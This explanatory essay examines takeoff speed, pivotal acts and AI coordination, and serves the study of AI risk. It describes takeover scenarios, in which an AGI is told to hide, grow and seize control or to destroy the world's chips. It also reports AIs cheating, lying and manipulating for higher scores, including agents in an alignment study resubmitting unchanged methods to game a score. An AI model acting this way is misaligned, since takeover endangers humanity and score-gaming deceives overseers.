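# Slow AI takeoff, pivotal acts and coordination among many AGIs

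## What a slow takeoff, a pivotal act and a world of many AGIs are

A pivotal act is a single large action, taken with the help of an advanced AI, that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. The term is used in the study of AI risk, particularly by researchers who expect several companies or states to reach very powerful AI within a few years of one another and doubt that all of them will be careful. Whether one actor could carry out such an act depends a good deal on how AI develops. If it goes from modest to overwhelming in a few weeks, the first group to get there may briefly have no equal. If it improves in steps, with each version widely used before the next arrives, rivals and governments will already have strong AIs of their own when someone first gets a very strong one.

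### AGI, alignment and takeoff

AGI (artificial general intelligence) is an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms the best people in virtually every field. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend, and researchers disagree about how much alignment to ask for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and probably the best-known pessimist in the field, asks for very little. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he says he would settle for an AGI that carries out one huge engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He argues that present methods are not on course to achieve even that.

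Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Much of the argument for a fast takeoff depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces its more capable successors. If the successors are better researchers, they produce the next generation sooner, and the process speeds up until it is limited by something else, such as chips, electricity or the time that experiments take. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that recursive self-improvement might be closer than many people believe, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. In November Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote that he could hardly imagine humanity keeping control of the process if it ran without constraints, according to Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026).

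### What makes a takeoff slow

"Slow takeoff" has two meanings in the literature, and they are far apart. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the book *Superintelligence*, used it for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries; in Bostrom's scheme a moderate one takes months or years and a fast one minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, sets this beside the test that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018. By Christiano's test a takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before its first doubling over one year. (There is a companion version, with an eight-year doubling before the first two-year one.)

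An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, a rate the world economy has never reached, and doubling in one year requires growth of 100%. The test requires the four-year doubling to be complete before the one-year doubling begins. Without that requirement, any one-year doubling would satisfy the test, because it would also be part of a four-year period in which output at least doubled.

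How gentle is a takeoff that passes? *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works through a simple case. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so that world output is just what people produce plus what AIs produce, and suppose AI output triples every year. With human output fixed at 100, the numbers run like this:

| Year | AI output | World output | Growth over the year |
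|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

The first one-year doubling comes between years 4 and 5. Output grows from 101 to 200 over the four years before it, and ordinary growth in human output, which the table leaves out, carries that past a full doubling. This is therefore a slow takeoff, even though AI goes from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the takeoff would not count as slow, because the first one-year doubling would come when AI output jumped from 12.5 to 125, and AI would have added only about an eighth to the economy in the four years before that. In this model, the line between slow and fast takeoff is at roughly a tripling of AI output per year, which is a higher rate than most people would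 expect from the word "slow".

"Slow" describes the shape of the approach to AGI, not its date. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that if you draw slow and fast takeoff on one graph, the slow curve is higher at every point, because weaker AIs are already doing a lot in a slow takeoff, while in a fast one they do little until the final jump. This assumes that both curves reach the top on the same date, so it compares how much happens before that date and doesn't predict the date itself. People hold every combination of views on the date and the shape. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, for instance, defends AGI soon and a gradual takeoff together, partly by arguing that a year during takeoff is worth more to safety than a year before it. Christiano, the person most associated with the slow view, warned on a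 podcast in November 2026 that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*.

*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* proposes "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", because readers will predictably take "slow" to mean that there is plenty of time. The objection is right, but "slow" has stuck. A slow takeoff is one in which weaker AIs change the world substantially before much stronger ones exist, and it may last only a few years.

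Christiano's test is an imperfect proxy for that, because it measures economic output and the dispute over pivotal acts is about power. An AI might become able to stop every rival project, or to kill everyone, before regulators and customers had let its predecessors do much, and output would then give very little warning. Someone could also lose the ability to steer events long before growth reached 19%.

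### What counts as a pivotal act

The entry *Pivotal act* on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. This high bar is meant to exclude lesser actions. The entry calls the term "guarded", meaning that people will be strongly tempted to stretch it and should resist.

Suppose a funder worried about human extinction offers grants for AI safety, but a researcher would rather write about driverless trucks and unemployment, a paper they know how to finish. To get a grant, the researcher argues that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and that hostile countries are more likely to race to build AI. Each step may be true, but thousands of other things also affect how friendly countries are, so the paper barely changes the chance of a good outcome.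 A pivotal act has to change that chance by a lot, and its effect can't be lost among so many other influences.

In Arbital's main example of a pivotal act, a limited AI can build devices for scanning human brains and running them as software. Its operators use it to copy fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, so each does about 27 years of thinking per day. The researchers still have to solve alignment and might fail, so this does not save the world. It counts as pivotal anyway because they can do centuries of unhurried work instead of racing everyone else at the same speed, and because the copies would not exist without the AI.

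The non-examples include curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The entry presumably includes the hypothesis as an example of something impressive and far off. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved it, and Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *AI #196* that Anthropic soon used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is strong evidence of how capable AI has become, and Wang took it as such, but it is still a non-example because the same companies went on building the same kind of systems the following week.

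The same entry illustrates the distinction with a card game. Someone deals from a deck that contains a few aces, which stand for superintelligences, until a black ace (ruin) or a red ace (success) turns up. Dealing 1% slower changes nothing important. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. Changing the aces left in the deck from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, although the game goes on. Arbital lists a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case, which is relevant to coordination.

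The meaning of "pivotal act" has narrowed since the term appeared on Arbital in 2015, according to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, whose writer heard nobody discuss it before 2020 and saw it spread after MIRI released a series of long written debates in 2021. Originally, a "pivotal" event could be good or bad, so an AI wiping out humanity was as pivotal as one saving it. This made the term useless for the question people most wanted to ask, which was what the easiest pivotal act would be, since destroying the world is presumably much easier than saving it. In late 2021 the Arbital entry was changed to match how researchers were using the term. "Pivotal act" now covers only the good events, "existential catastrophe" the bad ones, and "astronomically significant event" both.

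Much as the entry had predicted, people later stretched the term "pivotal act" to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A delay alone does not qualify. According to a reply under the same post, though, it can be part of a pivotal act if it comes with a way to turn the extra years into lasting safety. For example, a six-year delay is enough for someone who has a second plan that works in six years.

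### Yudkowsky's argument that somebody must act

*AGI Ruin* argues from four premises that a pivotal act is necessary.

1. Several groups will soon be able to build AGI. The chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. Yudkowsky's rough figure is that two years after the leader can destroy the world, five other actors can too.
2. One careless group is enough for ruin. An unaligned AGI above some level of ability kills everyone, so nobody gets to learn from the mistake and try again.
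3. Restraint by the careful does not stop the careless. If every large actor holds back, smaller ones get there later with less computing power, unless progress in both hardware and software halts across the whole Earth. A group that builds only weak, safe AI leaves the others just as free to go ahead.
4. For some time after the first AGI, only one group or a few will have it, and with it they can do things that the rest of the world cannot prevent. **This is the premise that takeoff speed affects.** (Yudkowsky asserts the first half and leaves the second mostly implicit.)
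5. Therefore one of those early groups must use its AGI, while few others have one, to keep anybody else from building an AGI that destroys the world.

His usual example of a pivotal act is an AGI that builds tiny machines to burn every GPU on Earth, the chips used to train AI. He chose it as a mild overestimate of the power required, and because he thinks every real candidate would be politically unacceptable today. He does not propose doing it. He also holds that no AI weak enough to be safe by default could carry out a pivotal act, a claim his critics dispute.

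The premise about several groups looks sound at the end of 2026, with Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all spending heavily on more capable systems. Yudkowsky's example of a careless actor looks weaker now. In 2022 he named Facebook's AI laboratory, whose leaders he accused of disdaining all talk of AGI safety. Facebook's parent company is Meta, where Wang now issues warnings about loss of control. But the argument requires only that some group be careless, and the number of groups keeps growing.

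A lead in AI can be measured in time or in capability, and takeoff speed determines how the two are related. A clock-time lead is how long the runner-up needs to reach the leader's current position. A capability lead is how much more the leader's AI can do than the runner-up's at the same moment. Suppose the runner-up is a year behind. If a year of progress makes AI moderately better at engineering, the leader has a moderately better engineer. If a year of progress takes AI from the level of a good engineer to something no human institution can match, the leader has a wholly different kind of opportunity. A fast takeoff therefore turns a small clock-time lead into a huge capability lead. A slow takeoff does not, at least on the simplest view, and it also surrounds the leader with people who have strong AIs and may object to having their chips destroyed.

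A decisive strategic advantage is a capability lead large enough that its holder could take control of the world. A GPU-burner would need something close to this. The advantage differs from a pivotal act because it is a power, which its holder may use badly or not use at all. Some pivotal acts might also need a much smaller lead, such as running fifty researchers at high speed, which doesn't require anyone else to submit.

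### A world of many AGIs

If no one gets that far ahead, the result is a multipolar world, in which several parties control AIs of comparable power. Intent alignment does not make such a world safe. An intent-aligned AGI does what the people in charge of it want, so AGIs controlled by a dozen rivals will serve a dozen sets of aims, some of them hostile. The danger depends largely on offense dominance, a condition in which attacking is easier than defending or takes fewer resources. Under offense dominance, each new owner of an AGI is one more party that could ruin everything, and Yudkowsky's claim that one careless group is enough to do so holds even if many others are careful. The claim is weaker if defending is easier, because the careful groups' AGIs might then contain the careless group's.

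There are two questions. Does gradual growth in AI capability make a pivotal act harder or easier for one actor? And when many AGIs run at once, what stops their owners, and the AGIs themselves, from cooperating well enough to avoid disaster, including on safety work that each party would like somebody else to pay for? The premise about the early lead connects the two questions. Without it, Yudkowsky's conclusion fails, because no group can act alone. The other three premises are unaffected. Several groups can still build AGI, one careless group may still be enough to cause disaster, and restraint by the careful still does not bind the rest. The danger that was supposed to make a pivotal act necessary therefore remains, and many parties with many AGIs have to deal with it together.

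## Arguments over whether gradual growth rules out a pivotal act by one actor

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), alignment researcher Seth Herd assumes that the technical work goes well and AGIs do what their owners tell them. Herd still expects disaster, because in a slow takeoff nobody is in a good position to stop AGI from spreading to people who will misuse it. Many people who expect a slow takeoff find it reassuring for nearly the same reason, since no single group can surprise the world.

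### Herd's argument and his change of mind

The original argument has five steps.

1. The first AGIs will take orders. People who run AGI projects like power, and they prefer their own values to the average of everybody's. Herd also thinks that an AGI that follows instructions is easier to build than one that pursues the good of humanity on its own judgement, partly because its owners can correct mistakes as they go. Even if that technical argument is weak, it gives the people in charge an excuse to do what they wanted to do anyway.
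2. In a slow takeoff, those AGIs have no clean way to stop everyone else. Nothing like Yudkowsky's chip-destroying machines will be within reach. The owners would have to sabotage existing projects by fairly conventional means and then monitor the world for new ones. This could fail, or escalate to nuclear war.
3. The first owners therefore probably hold back. Private owners may not have the nerve. Governments are more likely to try, but an attempt by a government is also more likely to start a nuclear war.
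4. AGI spreads, and soon many parties own AGIs that can improve themselves. Sooner or later somebody tells theirs to hide, grow stronger and take over.
5. Whoever does that first probably wins. Herd compares the situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once (a game in which each player gains by betraying the others, though all would do better if nobody did), with more players joining all the time. The winner may well be vicious, and the result extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

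*AI regulation may be more important than AI alignment* similarly argues that unless someone carries out a pivotal act, a world with aligned AGI will still contain many unsafe actors, so safety will have to come mainly from regulation.

Herd's argument depends on AGIs obeying their owners, which is a generous assumption. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a set of three public lectures, Christiano (2026) argues that current training produces AIs that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and that nobody has a reliable fix yet. If that is still true when the first AGI arrives, its owners can't count on it to carry out a pivotal act and then stop.

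The third step, where the first owners hold back, was doubtful from the start. In the original version, Herd already thought it naive to expect governments not to seize world-changing power while they could. Two days after posting, and after a long discussion with readers, he added a point that more or less replaces the step. He argued that the danger of letting AGI spread is so obvious that the first group or groups to control one will probably attempt a pivotal act even if it is risky.

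While the first version has AGI spreading without anybody acting, the revised version has somebody acting early, with poor tools, and possibly starting a war. On this revised view, gradual growth doesn't prevent the attempt but makes it more dangerous.

Herd hopes for a gentler outcome, in which the first people to talk with a superhuman AGI are alarmed enough to declare a worldwide moratorium on further AGI projects, promise to share the benefits widely, and enforce the ban with as little force as possible. He thinks humanity could survive for a while, though not indefinitely, with a handful of superintelligences under a few governments. In a later draft comment on US policy, published in *Seth Herd's Shortform*, he predicted that officials would notice what AGI means for national security and pursue it. He thought they might then work with China, or less plausibly alone, to slow its spread.

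The first owners of an AGI might not attempt a pivotal act. One reader expected AI companies not to try, since blocking competitors is risky, probably illegal and not generally a company's business. Another thought that an AGI capable enough to be dangerous could also warn its owners that treating the situation as winner-take-all was likely to end in disaster. Nobody has been in this position, so any answer is a guess about character and institutions. Takeoff speed matters to that guess mainly because it affects who the owners are, since a government is much more likely to be involved after several years of increasingly powerful AI.

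### If a first strike would win, wasn't the act possible?

The main objection to Herd, which a reader raised under his post, is that two of his claims conflict. He says that a pivotal act is very difficult in a slow takeoff, but also that once AGI has spread, the first to attack probably wins. To win, an attacker would have to stop everyone else from building AGI, or a new rival would soon displace it. That is what a pivotal act does, so a first strike can win only if a pivotal act is feasible. If it isn't, an attacker can't keep what it gains, which makes striking first much less attractive and the spread of AGI less dangerous than Herd believes.

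Herd agreed that the same capabilities serve both purposes, but he replied that an act can be possible and still be so bloody that decent people put it off, perhaps until only bloodier options remain. Meanwhile, someone worse may act first. A takeover by a tyrant would not count as a pivotal act, but it uses the same abilities. "Hide and raise an army" may be the first order a ruthless owner gives an AGI, though a conscientious owner would not start with it.

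Waiting until a pivotal act would do less harm is reasonable for an actor with no competitors, but a more ruthless competitor may act first. Suppose that stopping all other projects would at first kill ten million people, and that each year of AI progress cuts this number by a factor of ten. A ruthless party is willing to act immediately, while a careful one would wait three years, until the number fell to ten thousand. If both have equally good AIs, the ruthless party acts first, and the careful one would need a three-year lead to prevent this. If progress were ten times faster, it would need a lead of less than four months. On these made-up numbers, a slow takeoff is worse for careful actors even though the act becomes less harmful over time, and it is worse still if having more AGIs to stop increases the number of deaths.

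The objection also leaves out the possibility that an attacker could wreck the world without being able to rule it. If attacking were much easier than defending, one party could kill a large part of humanity and still be unable to stop the survivors from building AGI. No pivotal act would be possible in such a world, but the spread of AGI would still be extremely dangerous.

Whether the world is like that is a separate dispute. A second reader thought that biotechnology was the closest thing to a field where the attacker has such an advantage, and doubted that most others resemble it. A third pointed out that nuclear and biological weapons already favour the attacker, and that we are still here. Herd answered that AGI might let somebody win without suffering the retaliation that deters nuclear attacks, and that it might spread to far more owners than the nine countries that have nuclear weapons.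 (Experience with nine owners is also not much to go on.)

So if a first strike would win, the objection succeeds against the claim that slow takeoff makes a pivotal act impossible. It doesn't address the claim that, under slow takeoff, anyone we would want to carry out the act would find its downsides unacceptable.

### Weaker tools, closer rivals and more time

A slow takeoff hurts a would-be lone actor in several ways. Most obviously, the actor has less of a technical edge. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten post, describes a slow takeoff as one with many opportunities to influence events but "no real locus of control". Apart from the US and Chinese governments and perhaps the largest companies, no single party matters very much. In a sudden takeoff, by contrast, whoever has the first AI controls the whole process. An opinion piece from April 2026,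 The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, makes a similar point about countries: AI improves continuously, no single threshold confers a decisive advantage, and the American lead over China has shrunk from more than a year to two or three months. (That AI has had no such threshold so far is of course compatible with there being one later.)

A slow takeoff gives the leader longer to prepare a pivotal act, but it also makes rivals more alert and gives them longer to attack the leader. A government that has watched AI transform its economy and army for several years will not ignore a foreign project that is about to produce something much stronger. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that such a country doesn't know what it will face but knows that it may soon be too late to act, and might consider anything up to outright war. According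 to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argues that a state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence will provoke sabotage, including attacks on its data centers.

If weaker AIs earn a lot of money, companies and governments buy more chips to run them, and in more places, than if AI had little practical use until just before it became very powerful. A pivotal act would then have to disable or monitor more machines. Destroying the world's AI chips would also do more damage in an economy that depends on them, because it would shut down a good part of its hospitals, banks and power grids. Someone who would have accepted the damage in 2022 might reasonably refuse to cause it after a slow takeoff.

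A leader who waits for a better moment may also lose its lead. In an interview annotated in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano said that if a company built very powerful AI and delayed using it for safety reasons, there was a good chance that the AI or the techniques for building it would leak or be stolen. He was arguing for better security before anyone needs to slow down. The same risk would apply to a group holding an AGI in reserve for a pivotal act.

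On the other side, *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* argues that a slow takeoff makes it sensible to invest in governance and institutions, because the situation will look very different by the time the greatest danger arrives. In a fast takeoff, the risk never becomes much more obvious than it is now, so researchers should concentrate on the technical problem. *Please don't win the AI race* applies this reasoning to a ban on building stronger AI. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that a ban is feasible to enforce, but setting up enforcement would take years. A takeoff lasting years, unlike one lasting a few weeks, would leave time for that, for a treaty between the United States and China to grow into a global one, and for inspectors to check a suspected violation twice before anybody threatens to use nuclear weapons over it.

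A slow takeoff also makes it more likely that a state will back the leader. The US government has already moved in this direction. Common Dreams reports that a November 2025 executive order on the Genesis Mission compares the task ahead to the Manhattan Project. A great power has spies, soldiers and the authority to make laws, and a company that acts on its behalf is not committing a crime at home. A small state would help much less, because larger ones would be tempted to seize the AGI and the people who built it. But as Herd pointed out, a great power's involvement also means that a failed pivotal act could lead to nuclear war.

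Nearly all the advantages of a slow takeoff therefore go to governments, especially groups of governments. A company acting alone has weaker tools, closer competitors and warier neighbours, with few advantages to offset them. For a great power, the balance is less clear. Several great powers enforcing a ban together have much better prospects in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, but their ban would not be a pivotal act by one actor.

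A single actor can succeed only after its AI becomes good enough to carry out the act and before anyone else's AI becomes good enough to resist. Yudkowsky's best-case estimate is that only a very few actors will have AGI for between three months and two years. If progress is slow enough, rivals may become able to resist before anyone becomes able to act, and then no single actor could succeed. Chessen (2026) makes a related point about American policy in general in *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, a presentation for the research organisation RAND. Chessen sets out seven strategies for superintelligence, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and argues that each rests on unsettled assumptions and that committing too early or too late closes off options.

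### Is any AI both safe and strong enough?

If a fairly weak AI were enough for a pivotal act, a slow takeoff would help a careful leader, who would have that AI years before anything dangerous existed and could use it without rushing. Yudkowsky thinks no such AI is possible, and says in *AGI Ruin* that there are no "pivotal weak acts".

He argues, roughly, that preventing everyone else on Earth from building AGI takes great power, because many of them don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as you are. If there were an easy way to do it, people could do it today without AI. So the plan depends on the AI working out something that people can't. But an AI that can do that could also use its abilities against its operators, who would be relying on alignment that nobody has tested under the conditions that matter. They can't practise stopping every AI project in the world a thousand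 times, because other people will notice the first attempt. He thinks milder plans, such as having GPT-4 improve public debate by posting well-informed arguments on Twitter, might be nice but wouldn't stop a careless laboratory six months later.

A slow takeoff would make it very difficult for one actor to carry out a pivotal act. The early AIs would be too weak to do it, and by the time one was strong enough, rivals would have something similar. Yudkowsky says people can't carry one out today because their opponents are on the same level. In a slow takeoff, that would still be true at every later stage.

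Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, tested the claim in one of the debates that MIRI released in 2021. He suggested an AI that only produces plans. People would give it a situation and a goal, it would describe how to get from one to the other, and people would decide whether to carry out the plan. Yudkowsky granted that this might be somewhat safer than an AI that acts on its own, but he still thought it dangerous. He argued that if people could recognise a safe and easy plan, they would probably have found it already, so the AI's plan would involve technology that they don't understand well enough to check. He also argued that a system that can plan for imaginary situations would need very little alteration to plan for the real one.

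Christiano gives a different argument against the claim in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks the idea of a pivotal act is misguided, because AI can reduce the danger through many smaller contributions. Yudkowsky tends to picture an AI that improves itself very quickly before it is much use for anything else, whereas Christiano expects AI to improve itself the way people improve it, through research and development, and to get better at this gradually. He expects AIs to suggest ideas and find problems with them long before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double it, he thinks they should also be able to speed up alignment research a great deal. He also doubts that an AI good enough at research to matter must be equally good at manipulating people. He argues that its makers will have trained it mainly for research, and that in almost every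 field checking a proposal is much easier than coming up with one.

By late 2026 part of this looks right. AIs have proved famous theorems, so at least some useful AI has arrived before catastrophically dangerous AI. The part about alignment looks less secure. Christiano now describes the available fixes as partial, expects AI to start automating AI research within a year or two as it has already automated mathematics, and thinks developers should probably slow down now. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

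Christiano's 2022 argument depends on whether AI speeds up alignment research more than the rest of AI research. If AI makes both ten times faster, researchers do the same amount of alignment work before the danger point as they would have done without AI, but in a tenth of the time. They gain only if AI helps alignment more than capabilities, or helps it earlier. Christiano acknowledged that year that useful AI doesn't make the problem go away. He objected to the idea that self-improvement must bring AI to a lethal level of capability before anyone has had much help from it.

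Yudkowsky's claim also has a gap unrelated to alignment. People can't do some things because nobody knows how, and others because they don't have enough workers or time. A worldwide inspection system for AI chips, for example, would need a very large number of competent inspectors. A million copies of an AI with ordinary human ability could do that work without understanding anything that people don't. This makes "weak but sufficient" less absurd than Yudkowsky suggests. But more inspectors wouldn't remove the main obstacle, which is that governments haven't agreed to such inspections.

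In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch accepts everything Yudkowsky says here but draws the opposite conclusion. He agrees that nothing powerful enough to prevent all other AGIs is weak enough to be automatically safe, and he considers this a good reason for humanity not to encourage individual actors to try to prevent them. Yudkowsky thinks humanity must accept the danger to survive, but Critch does not think one actor has to bring about the good outcome alone.

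### How states would see a laboratory with overwhelming power

Many proposed pivotal acts have a modest aim, such as restricting who can own very powerful computers. But a laboratory would need something like a decisive strategic advantage to impose that aim on the whole world. Christiano points out that the same power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order on any other subject. Existing states would correctly see that power as a threat to their existence.

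A promise to stop after the computers would not help much. The laboratory's leaders might mean it, but no government could check, and by assumption none would be strong enough to punish them for breaking it. The leaders might also change their minds or lose their jobs. A prudent state would try to stop the project before it reached that point.

Christiano also questions whether a pivotal act is a better bet than ordinary political persuasion. Yudkowsky seems to think that overwhelming force is the most realistic way to get a policy like chip restrictions, even though he believes that building the AI to supply that force would run an enormous risk of killing everyone. Christiano argues that preferring this plan would require extreme confidence that persuasion will fail. He agrees that successful persuasion would be unusual by historical standards, but he gives it a much higher chance than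 Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving. He adds that Yudkowsky underestimates how hard it would be for a company to take over the world secretly, how strongly governments would respond, and how toxic the plan is.

Yudkowsky's side can reply that the alternative to a pivotal act usually doesn't work either. In the same essay, Christiano agrees that banning powerful AI would require international cooperation of a kind that has often failed, and says the pandemic lowered his confidence that humanity will rise to the occasion. The objection is also much weaker in a fast takeoff, where the laboratory might go from interesting to unstoppable before any government understood the situation. Christiano doesn't expect that, but for someone who does, whether governments would have time to react matters more than how they would react.

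In a slow takeoff, governments have time to respond, and Christiano's objection seems to me decisive against a private company that acts without a government. Its implications are less clear for a company that acts with one. The company's own government is no longer a threat, but other governments have just as much reason to be afraid, and some have nuclear weapons.

### How much time success would buy

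Thomas Cederborg doubts the assumption that stopping every competing project would give the winners plenty of time to work out what to do next. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* argues that the winners may still be competing with each other, and Cederborg calls the result internal time pressure.

His main scenario gives the winners almost every advantage. A group of people have been making themselves more intelligent, one generation at a time, and as a precaution they try each new version of the method on only a quarter of the group. They build a limited AI that copies them into software and gives them unlimited time to think, much like the fifty fast researchers in Arbital's example. It also keeps them calm and sane, and guarantees that the next AI they build will pursue exactly the goals they specify, so they only have to choose the goals. A majority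 can vote to launch a "sovereign" AI, which would then reshape the world, or to take away a member's vote.

Eventually the newest generation realises that the latest version of the method has altered their values. The others might find out at any time and disenfranchise them. If they wait, they lose all influence over what the sovereign AI protects, including things that only they now care about. They therefore want to launch something soon, and nobody has found a serious problem with one popular proposal. They are also the most capable people in the group and probably the most persuasive. They can truthfully argue that waiting is dangerous because a future generation might have alien values and hide them.

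The popular proposal may be flawed. Cederborg's example is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. One well-known version, based on a kind of parliament, gives extra influence to people who want to hurt others for its own sake. This problem went unnoticed for years, and Cederborg thinks that successfully building that version would be far worse than extinction. People clever enough to build the limited AI would not necessarily notice such problems. Putting someone on the moon takes different skills from predicting how the space programme will affect society, and selecting people for one may even select against the other.

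The scenario has many details, and Cederborg admits that each one makes it less likely. He offers it as a counterexample to the claim that a pivotal act would leave enough time to examine the options. One plausible case is enough for that purpose, but it is little evidence of how often events would unfold this way.

His second scenario is simpler and, I think, more worrying. Ordinary voters control the limited AI, and launching a sovereign AI requires the support of two thirds of them in a referendum. One side has two thirds today, but a minority with different values grows every year. The majority can take a chance on its favourite proposal now or lose the ability to choose it. This scenario doesn't depend on anyone secretly changing their mind or behaving strangely. A government that controlled the world's only AGI and expected to lose the next election would be in much the same position.

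One could design the limited AI to refuse any launch for, say, fifty years. That would remove the reason to rush, provided nobody could repeal the rule. But the people with a majority at the start would have to agree to give up their advantage while they were still hurrying to stop everyone else. A slow takeoff makes such an agreement harder to reach if the act needs the backing of several governments that disagree about what the delay is for.

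## Arguments for many smaller steps in place of one act

Christiano would rather have aligned AIs do a great deal of useful work, none of it decisive. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he suggests that they could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and use up the "free energy" that a rogue AI would need to grow explosively. Free energy here means unclaimed resources and openings, such as badly secured computers and profitable work that nobody is doing yet.

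Small steps can add up to a large reduction in risk. As an invented example, suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% a year, or 65% over ten years. A measure that cuts the yearly risk by a third would lower the ten-year figure to 50%, too small a change to count as pivotal. Three such measures, each cutting the remaining yearly risk by a third, would lower it to 26%. Someone with Yudkowsky's outlook would object that the yearly risk rises as AI improves, so the measures would have to keep getting stronger too.

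### Speeding up alignment research

AIs already do some alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of five AI agents work on ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training). Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again, for up to two days.

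On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new result − old result) / (perfect result − old result)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third therefore scored zero, though its ordinary average would have been 60%. This makes it hard to score well by fixing only what one test measures.

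The best methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 human researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the people. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of runs, for instance by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

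Gains like these do not always carry over to real products. In April 2026, Anthropic had copies of Claude look for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher, a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the teacher's performance and the strong model's full ability in a week. The copies of Claude closed 97% of the gap in five more days, for about $18,000, but The Decoder reported that the gains then vanished in a production model.

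The larger difficulty is that Chen and colleagues chose faults with good public tests, and much of alignment has no such tests. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that nobody can safely release a possibly hostile AI to see whether it does harm. Researchers have to measure something else, such as honesty in artificial situations, and then judge how much it reveals. People are bad at such judgements, and an AI trained to win their approval will tend to make the mistakes they don't notice. This could happen even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage anything.

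Combining the evidence is also error-prone. If ten independent studies each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if the studies share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being wrong, and they would all miss the flaw if it were wrong, that chance is at least 5%. Copies of the same AI are especially likely to share assumptions because they were trained on the same data.

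Work on capabilities is probably easier to automate than work on alignment, because it mostly has clear measures of success. This is a problem for Christiano's argument, which requires AI to help alignment more than it helps the rest of AI research, or to help it earlier. A slow takeoff gives people more time to check the alignment work, provided that developers wait for them to finish.

### Demonstrating the risk

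In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government before the announcement, and they moved up their own switch to newer standards without these weaknesses from several years away to the first half of 2027. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the US National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat", and that a coalition including Apple, Google and Oracle wanted everyone to switch faster.

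So a demonstration can get powerful outsiders to act quickly. But this was an easy case. The replacement standards already existed, security agencies have long understood broken codes, and switching leaves every company free to keep building stronger AI. The findings also showed that AI is powerful, not that an AI might turn on its makers. The companies are sensibly withholding their methods, so most people have to take the danger on trust, and the same will often be true of other demonstrations that involve dangerous abilities.

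Christiano himself did not expect demonstrations to resolve the disagreement early enough. He wrote in 2022 that there would probably be no strong consensus about catastrophically risky AI until such systems posed a meaningful existential risk every year.

### Using up the free energy

Christiano imagines aligned AIs making it harder for a rogue AI to get money, computers or weapons. They would do the jobs it could have done for pay, make computers much harder to break into, and improve the equipment of armies and police so that it has no great advantage over them. He adds a grimmer option, in which aligned AIs break into every vulnerable computer before a hostile AI can.

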